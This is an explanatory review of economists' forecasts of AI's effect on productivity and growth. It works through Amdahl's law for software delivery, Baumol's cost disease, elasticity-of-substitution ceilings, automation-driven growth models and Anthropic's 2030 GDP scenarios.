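Acemoglu's estimate of the share of work that AI affects differs from Aghion and Bunel's by a factor of seven, while their estimates of time savings differ by a factor of 1.5. More trials measuring time savings on individual tasks would therefore not settle their disagreement. To find out which estimate of the share is more accurate, economists need to know which tasks firms use AI for and how much they pay people to do them.

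### Old models, new goods and faster science

Acemoglu's estimate of time savings comes from studies of ChatGPT in early 2023 and an older customer support assistant. Newer models can do more tasks and save more time on some of them, so at least three of his four inputs were probably too low for a forecast that runs into the 2030s.

Suh and Oh's mid-2025 Korean survey found an average time saving of 1.4% across all workers. With labor at 57% of the economy's costs, that is a saving of 0.8% of total costs, more than Acemoglu forecast for ten years. Workers reported these savings themselves, and they may have used the time for leisure instead of producing more. But if the reports are even roughly right, time savings passed his forecast within about a year of its publication, though they still have to be turned into output.

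Acemoglu conceded in an October 2026 interview that AI agents had arrived faster than he expected, but said that firms were still slow to use them in production, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity*. In July he still expected AI to be able to take over less than 5% of work within ten years, according to a Chinese translation of his essay on the website Huxiu. That is close to the 4.6% of the economy (19.9% × 23%) in his original calculation.

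Another objection, made in the blog post *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, is that the paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the largest ones. A drug that doesn't exist yet has no share of spending, so Hulten's theorem gives it no weight, however valuable it turns out to be. This is a good reason not to read 0.7% as a limit on AI's total effect, but it doesn't show that the formula is wrong about the savings on existing tasks.

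Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reports that Acemoglu considers new kinds of work the more promising route to large gains. Acemoglu doubts that the industry will take this route, because he thinks it focuses too much on replacing people.

Faster science could matter even more, because it could raise the growth rate permanently. Aghion and Bunel exclude it from their estimate of 0.68 points, which they say may be a lower bound for that reason. Their examples are AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and GNoME, which proposes new materials. But they note that millions of proposed materials still have to be tested in a laboratory, and that the timing of any effect on growth is very uncertain. They also give a reason to lower the estimate, which is that a few large companies control much of the data and computing power that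 AI requires and could keep out new competitors.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest growth of 4–5% a year as a reasonable baseline for the next 10–15 years, though they stress that they are not making a forecast. This baseline is far above what Acemoglu's formula gives with either set of inputs. In their view, double-digit growth would require both fast automation across the economy and explosive progress from automated research, which they treat as a separate assumption. Trials give economists at least a rough figure for the time AI saves on a report or a piece of code, but economists have no comparable measurement of how much AI-assisted research adds to national productivity. Any estimate that includes it therefore depends much more on the economist's assumptions.

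## How far do the steps AI does not speed up limit the gain?

Economists' forecasts differ mostly because economists disagree about how much of the economy's work AI will speed up. The share of work that AI speeds up also limits the gain within a single project. A company that writes its code five times as fast still has to decide what to build, then test, review and release it. If those steps take as long as before, customers get the product only a little sooner.

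### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl described a limit on making computers faster by adding processors. Extra processors can share some of a program's work, but other parts have to run one step at a time and take as long as ever. The formula named after him is:

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

In a work process, p is the share of the original time spent on the steps AI speeds up, s is the speedup on those steps, and S is the speedup of the whole process.

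Suppose writing code is 30% of the work of delivering a feature, and AI makes it five times faster. Out of every 100 hours, the 30 spent coding shrink to six and the other 70 stay the same, so delivery takes 76 hours and is 1.32 times as fast. If coding became instant, the other 70 hours would remain and delivery would be 1.43 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up only a share p of the original work time, the overall speedup S can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p), however fast AI makes that share.

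This limit depends heavily on what counts as coding. Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers for *Time Warp* and found that they spent about 11% of their week coding new features, 12% in meetings, 9% debugging and 5% reviewing code. Only 8% of invited developers completed the survey, which ran in mid-2024 during a security drive that may have changed their usual week. Bain & Company's *Technology Report* puts writing and testing code at 25–35% of the time from idea to launch. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a study in which coding and related work such as debugging took more than 60% of developers' time.

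| Work that AI speeds up | Share of time (p) | Overall speedup if that work is 5 times faster | Overall speedup if it is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding new features, Kumar and colleagues | 11% | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| Writing and testing code, middle of Bain's range | 30% | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| Coding broadly defined, cited in *Knowledge Activation* | 60% | 1.92 | 2.50 |

The value of p can also depend on whether it is measured in working hours or calendar time. A change that waits three days for a reviewer adds three days to the launch date but perhaps only half an hour of work. Faster coding could then cut a company's costs noticeably without making the launch much earlier.

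### From more code to more software

The best evidence on the other steps comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work on their own.

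| What the researchers counted | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

If the rise in commits measures the speedup of coding and the rise in releases measures the speedup of the whole process, Amdahl's law implies that p, the share of the original time spent on coding, is about 36%. Using lines of code instead of commits gives about 25%. Both are close to Bain's range, but this is only a rough check because commits and releases vary in size.

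The study wasn't a randomized trial, and developers may adopt AI when they are about to get busier. The researchers matched developers on their earlier activity and found no similar jump when people adopted coding tools without AI, which makes this less of a concern. Their data leave out most software that companies build for internal use, but Chen and Stratton found a similar gap between code and finished software inside firms.

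The limit can be tighter than Amdahl's law implies, because the law assumes that people can move the time they save to other steps. Demirer, Musolff and Yang model what happens if they can't. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, so extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer's time. At that elasticity, if 1% more code initially leads to 0.5% more finished changes and the amount of reviewing stays the same, even unlimited code would produce only 26% more finished changes. Amdahl's law with p at 50% would allow 100% more. A company with separate programmers and reviewers may therefore gain little until it moves people into reviewing.

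Even finished software may go unused. The same researchers found that the number of new apps rose in most of the four large marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

### Queues, reviews and failures

Unfinished work piles up when coding speeds up more than the steps after it. The testing company CircleCI analyzed more than 22 million automated test and build runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), in the company's newsletter Confident Commit, reports that activity on separate copies of the code, where developers prepare changes, had grown 40% since the first quarter, while activity on the main version had grown only 17%. The typical project's main version was no busier than in the second quarter.

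The newsletter explains the resulting delay with Little's law, under which the average time a change takes equals the number of changes in progress divided by the number finished per week. A team with 20 changes in progress that finishes 10 a week takes two weeks per change. If faster coding with AI lets the team have 40 in progress but it still finishes 10 a week, each change takes four weeks, so customers wait twice as long for it.

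Code review is a likely bottleneck. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with code from agents. Only 38% relied on automated tests to check agents' work, and 12% on another AI tool. Many teams could therefore still automate more of their checking.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros. Individual developers kept their gains from AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster than those gains. The extra review time doesn't necessarily cancel the gains, because review starts as a small part of the job. At Microsoft, making coding five times faster would save 8.8% of the week. Review takes 5% of the week, so doubling it would reduce the saving to 3.8%.

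Google's research program on software delivery, DORA, has found a similar tradeoff. Harvey (2025) writes in *DORA 2025* that AI improves the rate at which teams deliver software, "but often at the cost of stability". A release is unstable if it breaks something or needs an urgent fix. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on a global survey in summer 2025, concluded that problems at later steps often cancel local productivity gains. But *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) notes that DORA's data are observational, so they don't show that AI causes the instability.

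DORA's May 2026 report on the financial return from AI gives more alarming figures. According to the blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), incidents per pull request rose 242% and monthly incidents rose nearly 60%. If both were totals for the same teams, pull requests would have fallen by more than half, but the post also reports faster delivery. The two figures probably come from different samples or kinds of average, so we shouldn't put much weight on either.

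The report's financial model makes the more modest assumption that the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6%. Even this can create a lot of extra work, because a team that goes from 100 changes to 130 would go from 5 failures to 7.8, an increase of 56%. It would still deliver 29% more successful changes, so AI would be worthwhile unless failures are very expensive.

Managers also take on some of the extra work. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that, in a survey by the software company Atlassian, engineering leaders said they spent more time than developers managing and correcting AI output. Only 28% of developers noticed less friction in their work than before AI.

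### Chains of tasks

Many of the remaining steps are checks on what AI has just done. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that handing adjacent steps to AI can remove the checks between them.

Their example is a data scientist who defines a question, finds the data, analyzes it, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the three middle steps separately, the data scientist has to check the data, the analysis and the report. If AI does them as a chain, the data scientist checks only the report. The disadvantage is that one failed step ruins the chain, and AI has to start it again. The expected human time is:

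time for a chain = time to prompt AI and check the last step ÷ chance that every step succeeds

The researchers give an example with three steps, which we can put in minutes:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the company considers each step separately, it uses AI only for the third. The first two steps take 25 and 6 minutes by hand, and the third takes 4 ÷ 0.9, or 4.4, minutes with AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes.

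If AI does all three steps as a chain, they all succeed in only 26% of attempts, so the worker needs about four attempts on average. Each attempt takes four minutes to prompt and check, for a total of 15.6 minutes. Giving AI the second step is worthwhile even though it usually gets that step wrong, because this saves the worker 25 minutes of work on the first.

The order of the steps therefore matters as well as their number. In another of the paper's examples, AI is fairly good at two of four steps and bad at the other two. If the good and bad steps alternate, the company does best to use no AI, and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two good steps are next to each other, AI can do them as a chain, and the work takes about 24 minutes. An estimate based on the share of exposed tasks would be the same in both cases, because half the steps are exposed.

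Chains can also make progress in AI save time unevenly. The paper describes a two-step job that takes 14 minutes by hand, with one step much harder for AI than the other. As AI's success rate on the easier step rises from 50% to 92%, the company uses AI only for that step, and the total falls to about 10 minutes. Above 92%, chaining both steps becomes worthwhile, and each further improvement saves much more time. The total then falls continuously, reaching four minutes when AI is perfect.

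The model favors chains by assuming that AI costs nothing per attempt, the final check catches every error, and checking a long chain takes no longer than checking one step. The researchers note that chains can still be worthwhile if longer ones take somewhat more checking. Missed errors are a more serious problem. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites a physicist who found an invalid calculation in an AI agent's code, although the code had passed its numerical tests. A person who checks only the final result could easily miss such a mistake.

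Demirer, Horton and colleagues also found signs of chains in actual use of AI. They combined Anthropic's records of which tasks people give to Claude with information on the order of tasks in business processes and occupations. Tasks done with AI were next to each other far more often than expected by chance. Among similar tasks, those next to other tasks done with AI were also more likely to be done with AI. This fits the theory, but it doesn't measure how much time chains save.

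### When the limit gives way

Amdahl's law is arithmetic, so it holds whenever its assumptions do. The most common mistake in applying it is to treat p, the share of the work that AI speeds up, as fixed. Autocomplete helped only with writing code, but recent agents can also edit files, run tests and submit a finished change for review. The table shows how the overall speedup changes as p rises.

| Share of time AI speeds up (p) | Overall speedup if that work is 5 times faster | If it is 10 times faster | If it is instant |
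|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.27 | 2.70 | 3.33 |
| 0.9 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | No limit |

If AI speeds up fivefold the steps that take 30% of a project's time, the whole project goes 1.32 times as fast. Raising that share to 90% increases the overall speedup to 3.57, while making the original 30% ten times as fast increases it only to 1.37. Better models can therefore add little for years if they only write code faster, then add a lot once they can also test and review it.

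Companies can also redesign the process around the step that has become fast. Spotify more than doubled the number of code changes it merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). It then changed how it tests and monitors software and undoes bad releases to handle the volume. In *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026) expect the largest gains from such redesigns, which can reorder or eliminate steps. They argue that most organizations still use AI to speed up tasks inside old processes, where a draft written faster still waits just as long for approval.

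Redesign is expensive, and existing companies must meet quarterly targets while they do it. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), DORA expects productivity to dip for one to three months after a company adopts AI before output climbs. A trial that ends during the dip would underestimate the eventual gain.

Amdahl's law also assumes that steps happen one after another. Suppose a feature takes three days to code, three to test and four to design and review. If one agent tests each part while another writes the next, coding and testing together could take little more than three days, cutting the total from ten days to about seven without making any step faster. However, Confident Commit's figures suggest that many teams use agents to start more features at once, which doesn't help if the same people have to review them all.

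People may also want more of whatever becomes faster to produce. The computer scientist John Gustafson made a similar point about Amdahl's law in 1988, that people who get a faster computer often tackle bigger problems instead of solving the same one sooner. Suppose a developer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week coding, becomes five times faster at it, and still spends 12 hours on it. Those 12 hours now produce as much code as 60 did before. Together with the 28 hours of other work, the developer does what used to take 88 hours, or 2.2 times as much as before, compared with the 1.32 times that Amdahl's law gives.

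The 2.2 is a real gain in output only if the additional code is worth what it would have cost to write by hand. Engineers in the case study *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) described using agents for exploration and for tasks they would otherwise have put off. Such work probably has some value, but less than the work they were already doing, or they would have done it sooner.

### Claims to replace whole jobs

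When an AI company says its models can do a job from end to end, it is making a claim more about p, the share of the work that AI speeds up, than about s, the speedup on that share. Valuing AI's market at the wages for all knowledge work makes sense only if p can get close to 1. A trial on a single task can't test whether it can, however large the speedup, because the trial leaves out the rest of the job.

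Under Amdahl's law, AI can make a whole job ten times as fast only if it speeds up at least 90% of the work, even if it does that part instantly. For Max Levchin's statement that AI made Affirm's engineers five times more productive to be true, AI has to speed up at least 80% of their work, or 89% if it makes that part ten times faster instead of instant. That is possible with good agents, but AI would have to speed up most of the debugging, reviewing, planning and meetings as well as the coding.

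The more of a job AI speeds up, the more the remaining few percent limit the gain. If a person still has to spend 5% of the original time checking the work, the job can't become more than 20 times as fast. Removing that check requires very reliable AI. In a job with 20 steps, an AI that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, completes the whole job correctly only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it still fails almost one time in five. An investor assessing a claim to replace whole jobs would learn more from how often customers accept the AI's work unchecked, and how much its mistakes cost them, than from how fast it works.

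## What happens to growth when some sectors improve much faster than others?

Industries that improve slowly can hold back an economy, just as slow steps hold back a single job. If AI makes programming and legal research much cheaper but leaves nursing and construction as they are, people may spend a growing share of their money on nursing and construction. National growth then depends more and more on industries that barely improve, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

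### Why slow-improving services become expensive

The economists William Baumol and William Bowen described the problem in a 1966 study of the performing arts. A Beethoven string quartet needs as many musicians today as it did in the 19th century, but musicians' real wages have risen greatly, according to Wikipedia's *Baumol's cost disease*. When productivity rises elsewhere, employers in stagnant industries have to raise pay or their workers will leave for better-paid jobs.

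Suppose a lamp and a haircut each take an hour of work, wages are $20 an hour and labor is the only cost. Each then sells for $20. If lamp makers become ten times as productive and lamps still sell for $20, an hour of lamp making brings in $200, and competition for workers pushes wages up to that level. Barbers will stay in their trade only if they also earn $200 an hour, so a haircut now costs as much as ten lamps. An hour's pay still buys one haircut, so haircuts have become more expensive only relative to lamps.

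Baumol's 1967 model of growth has one sector where output per hour rises steadily and another where it never changes. Both pay the same wage, which follows productivity in the first sector, so the second sector's costs rise without limit. If people keep buying the two sectors' output in the same ratio, more and more workers have to move into the second sector, and growth in the whole economy falls toward zero.

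William Nordhaus tested these ideas in *Baumol's Diseases*, using data on US industries from 1948 to 2001. Relative prices rose in the industries with slow technological progress. Those industries also took up a growing share of the economy, which tended to lower overall productivity growth. But their real output fell relative to that of other industries, a ratio that Baumol's example held fixed.

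It is harder to say which industries will stay stagnant. In Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease*, a panel of economists mostly accepted that the disease exists, but some thought health care and education could become more efficient than people commonly assume. AI will weaken the disease if it improves those two sectors, but worsen it if it mainly improves industries that were already progressing quickly.

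### Two goods in a fixed ratio

The lamp economy shows how strong the limit can be. Suppose people work 100 hours, half on lamps and half on haircuts, and always want one lamp with each haircut. Each takes an hour, so they start with 50 of each. If lamps then take a tenth of the time, a lamp and a haircut together take 1.1 hours instead of two, and 100 hours produce about 91 of each. Output is 1.82 times as high, although half the economy has become ten times as productive.

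Lamp making now takes 9% of all hours, and haircuts take 91%. Making lamps another ten times faster would raise output to 1.98 times the original. Even if lamps took no time, people could produce only 100 haircuts, so output could at most reach twice the original.

Growth therefore slows even if technology keeps improving at the same rate. If lamp makers become 5% more productive every year and barbers never improve, the economy grows 2.4% in the first year, but growth falls to 1.3% a year after 20 years and 0.4% after 50. An AI lab could report the same improvement in its models every year while each improvement added less to national growth.

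### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how much people change the mix of goods they buy when relative prices change. If lamps become 1% cheaper relative to haircuts, people buy about σ% more lamps for each haircut. If σ is 0, they buy the two in a fixed ratio whatever the prices. If σ is 0.5, halving the relative price of lamps makes people buy 41% more lamps per haircut. That is not enough to offset the lower price, so lamps take a smaller share of their spending.

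Let a be the improving good's initial share of hours and spending, and g the number of times more productive it becomes. If σ is constant and workers can change jobs freely, total output rises by a factor of:

(a × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

When σ is below 1, the term with g shrinks toward zero as the good improves. What remains is the ceiling:

(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

When a and σ are both 0.5, the ceiling is 0.5⁻², or four times the original output. The table gives the ceiling for other values of σ when each good starts with half of all hours.

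| σ | Output if lamp making is 10 times as productive | If 100 times | Ceiling | Lamps' share of hours at 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 2.08 | 2.55 | 2.69 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 3.31 | 4 | 24% |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | None | 50% |
| 2 | 5.5 | 50.5 | None | 91% |

When σ is 1, output has no ceiling because people keep spending half their money on lamps, however cheap lamps get. Each doubling of lamp productivity then raises total output by another 41%. When σ is above 1, people spend a growing share on lamps as lamp productivity rises, so each doubling raises output by a larger percentage than the last.

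Nordhaus's results suggest that σ is between 0 and 1 across broad industries, since people bought relatively less from the stagnant industries but spent a larger share of their money on them. The inference is rough because people also spend more on some services as they get richer.

When σ is 0, the ceiling is the same as in Amdahl's law, with hours in the economy in place of hours in a project. Baumol's account also covers wages, prices and changes in what people buy. For example, pay can rise for the people who do the remaining work. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that there are now more radiologists, and that their pay is higher. Reading scans is only part of their job, so machines that read scans can make the rest of their work more valuable.

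### What if workers can't move?

The ceiling is much lower if the people whose work AI takes over can't move to other work, because the size of its exponent falls from 1/(1 − σ) to σ/(1 − σ). In the fixed-ratio economy, lamp makers who can't cut hair add nothing to output by making more lamps. Demirer, Musolff and Yang calculated that the output of finished software can rise by at most 26% if companies add no reviewers, which is this lower ceiling with a = 0.5 and σ = 0.25.

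Jones and Tonetti (2026) use the lower ceiling for two thought experiments in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Software is about 2% of US output, so unlimited software would raise output by only 2% at a σ of 0.5. Unlimited productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of output, would raise total output by about 18% at a σ of 0.3.

These results don't account for what displaced workers might do next. If all the people and equipment freed from cognitive work could move to the other two thirds of the economy, output could rise by as much as 78%. The actual gain would be smaller, because a former accountant can't immediately wire a building. But it would exceed 18% in the long run, as people retrain and firms build different equipment.

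### How low is σ?

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for σ. They base it on studies that estimate the elasticity of substitution between machines and labor at 0.3 to 0.7. In their model, these estimates are upper limits on σ because they include firms' ability to automate additional tasks.

They also point to information technology's share of income in US private business, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. We would expect this if σ is below 1, because the fall in price then outweighs the rise in quantity. The decline is weaker evidence about AI, which can do a much wider range of work than earlier computers.

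If AI follows the same pattern, that is another reason market-size estimates based on present wages are too high. Suppose half of all spending goes to work that AI makes ten times cheaper, and people buy everything in fixed proportions. That work's share of spending falls to 9%. The economy grows to 1.82 times its former size, but the market for the work shrinks to about a third of its former real value. At a σ of 0.5, growth in the economy would make up for the smaller share if the work became ten times cheaper, but not if it became 100 times cheaper.

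### Growth by automating new tasks

The ceiling is fixed only while AI improves the same set of tasks. When firms automate another task, *a* rises and so does the ceiling. Aghion, Jones and Jones built a growth model on this idea in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, in which people do each task until firms automate it. Automating more tasks raises the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, but accumulating more machines makes what they produce cheaper, which lowers that share.

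These forces can balance if firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. People eventually do almost none of the tasks, yet growth stays steady and workers still earn about two thirds of income. The model could explain how the United States automated so much work in the 20th century without a lasting acceleration in growth.

The ceiling formula shows why growth stays steady. Suppose people do 20% of tasks, σ is 0.3, and firms automate 2% of the remaining tasks this year. People can then concentrate on 19.6% of tasks, which raises the ceiling by 2.9%. Automating another 2% of what remains next year raises it by 2.9% again. Leaving aside other sources of productivity growth:

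long-run growth ≈ share of remaining tasks automated each year ÷ (1 − σ)

Jones and Tonetti estimate that firms had automated 33% of tasks in US private business by 1950 and 81% by 2023. Firms therefore automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, which would produce growth of 2.4%, close to the long-run US rate. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks already automated, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

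However, the automation figures come from ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti asked to list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in different years. The results depend heavily on those judgments. In the main estimate, machines' productivity on their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. Halving the automation rate lowers that minimum to 0.1 points. The estimates also depend on σ. Setting σ to 0.1 reduces the loss from stopping automation from 87% to 57%.

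### Two simulations of AI

Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, which produces better machines and therefore more automation. In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern in private business, and in the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry. The table uses the March 2026 version of their paper.

| | AI continues the past pattern | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
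|---|---|---|
| Yearly lead of machines' productivity growth over people's | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Share of remaining tasks automated each year at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth in income per person | 2.5% by 2075 | Almost 10% by 2040 |
| Strength of the feedback | 0.95 | 2.06 |

In the slower simulation, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. The January version by Jones and Tonetti gave 19%, and Jones's slides from May give 15%, so these numbers are still changing. The slides also show faster growth in the other simulation, which reaches 13% a year by 2040.

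Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth in both simulations eventually falls to 0.5% a year, which is how fast Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the slower simulation, these two futures look almost identical for 75 years, so we might not be able to tell from the next few decades of growth figures which one we are heading for.

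The last row of the table measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. When the value is above 1, growth accelerates without limit unless people are always needed for some tasks. It is approximately:

(growth in people's own productivity + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ initial growth in total output

If people improve by 0.5% a year and total output grows by 3%, an automation rate of 1.7% gives a value of about 1, and a rate of 4% gives about 2. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 at the slower automation rate gives 1.3, which is also enough for explosive growth. The forecast of slow growth is therefore sensitive to the automation rate and σ, neither of which economists have measured well.

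Jones concludes that rapid growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of "weak links", the tasks that hold back everything else. Conversable Economist summarizes the published version of his argument in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The title fits the slower simulation much better than the faster one, where growth is already far above its historical rate by 2040. Jones calls AI the most transformative technology of the modern era, and he is skeptical mainly about how soon its effects will arrive.

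### When automation outruns the drag

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models one way that automation could keep spreading. In the model, doing a task produces data that improves machines at that task. When σ is low, people can't easily do without the hard tasks. This makes those tasks bottlenecks, but it also means that firms keep doing them and collect the data needed to automate them.

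The economy approaches full automation if σ is no greater than 1/η, where η describes how strongly additional data improves machines. This includes the cases with σ below 1. Full automation still takes a long time if the stock of machines stays fixed, because the share of tasks left to people falls more and more slowly. That share might halve in ten years and then take another twenty to halve again. But if people can invest in more machines, growth explodes in finite time.

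Wages stagnate in this model because people keep losing tasks to machines, which offsets each gain in productivity. Fast output growth would therefore not guarantee fast wage growth. In Baumol's economy, by contrast, wages keep rising because employers still need people.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also found that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if firms automate tasks fast enough (*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, 2026). Trammell and Korinek concluded from a wider review of models that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically (*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, 2023). Jones and Tonetti agree about full automation, and growth also explodes in their faster simulation unless some tasks always need people.

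Both sides can accept a σ below 1. They differ mainly in how fast they assume the set of tasks that need people will shrink, and whether it will reach zero. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the same point about AI research, where growth slows if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) gives two reasons to think Jones and Tonetti underestimate the speed. In their model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks, whereas real companies have a strong incentive to work on whichever task is holding them back. The model also has no digital workers whose numbers could grow with investment in AI. These are good objections, but Coey doesn't calculate how much they would change the forecast, and acknowledges that suggesting improvements is much easier than building a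 model with them.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) goes further and forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It argues that robots will match people at general physical work around 2030, after which σ won't matter much because the remaining bottlenecks, such as energy, won't be human labor. The post bases this partly on METR's finding that AI can complete increasingly long tasks. That trend is good evidence of progress in software, but it doesn't show that robots will soon be able to do physical work such as rewiring an old building.

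At the historical automation rate of 1.7% a year, people's share of tasks halves about every 41 years. With σ at 0.3, growth of 10% a year would require that share to halve about every 10 years, and growth of 30% about every three, for as long as the economy still needs people. AI would have to take over entire tasks at that pace, including physical ones.

Living standards can rise greatly even if growth eventually slows, as Coey (2025) points out about cost disease. If AI did 95% of the economy's work at no cost and people moved into the other 5%, output could be 20 times as high even with fixed proportions, or 72 times as high with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3. After that rise, growth would slow to the rate of improvement in the remaining work.

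## What would have to happen for the largest growth forecasts to come true?

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Because Anthropic's growth scenarios all come from one model with different inputs, they help show what the high forecasts require. Depending on the inputs, the model gives US growth of 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% in 2030.

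### Inside Anthropic's scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, treat the economy as a collection of tasks and weight each task by what workers earn from it. In their model, AI can affect only the tasks of cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of workers.

The share of tasks people do with AI depends on how many tasks it can affect and how often they use it for those tasks. In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30% of all tasks by 2030 and people use it for 40% of those, so they do 12% of all tasks with AI. Each task done with AI costs 36% less.

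AI can help a worker finish a task sooner, or it can automate the task, so that the worker has to find something else to do. Automation may also create new tasks for people. In the modest scenario, one new task appears for every two that AI automates, but in the extreme scenario no new tasks appear.

Displaced workers don't find new jobs immediately. In the modest scenario, job searches outside a worker's old group of occupations are 17% as effective as searches within it, based on past job changes. In the extreme scenario, they are 4% as effective. Pay in cognitive jobs also falls slowly, so firms lay people off.

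| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Time or cost saving on those tasks | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of those tasks AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Total factor productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
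| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and write that the evidence can't yet rule out any of them. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated what is already visible in the data.

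### Why each additional task adds more

Each percentage point of tasks done with AI adds about 0.4% to GDP in the modest scenario, 0.7% in the substantial one and 1.1% in the extreme one. The effect grows partly because AI saves more on each task in the larger scenarios. In the substantial scenario, Hulten's theorem gives a TFP rise of 0.6 (labor's share of income) × 0.12 (the share of tasks done with AI) × 0.45 (the logarithm of the speedup), or about 3%.

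Automation also adds to the gain. An accountant who uses AI as an assistant still spends some time on each task. If AI does the task alone, the accountant can do other work, so total output can rise even if the machine costs as much as the accountant did.

We solved the paper's equations with different inputs to see how much automation matters. If workers could change jobs immediately, the extreme scenario would raise GDP by about 43%, compared with 32% after losses from unemployment and slow job changes. If AI only assisted workers, the 43% gain would fall to about 21%. But if AI automated as many tasks as in the extreme scenario and saved only 26% on each, the gain would still be about 31%. Extreme growth in this model therefore depends more on whether AI can do tasks without people than on the time saved per task, which most trials measure.

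The extreme scenario also depends on enormous investment. The stock of machines, buildings and other capital ends up 56% larger than it would be without AI. In the model, that stock is normally worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so the extra capital is worth nearly two years of GDP, or about $66 trillion. To add it between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, investors would have to spend an extra $19 trillion a year, more than half of US GDP.

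The speed of investment is probably the least realistic part of the scenario. Korinek and colleagues defend it by arguing that automated office work mostly requires computing equipment, which companies can build in a year or two and finance from around the world. If capital responds less to higher returns, they find that GDP rises 21% instead of 32%, but this still requires about $39 trillion of extra capital.

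### Who buys the output

The model assumes that firms can sell everything they produce. In the extreme scenario, workers' total income is almost the same as it would be without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher. Ghosts of Electricity's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* asks who would buy the extra output if wages became a much smaller share of income. If firms expected weak sales, they might stop investing, and the economy would produce less than it could.

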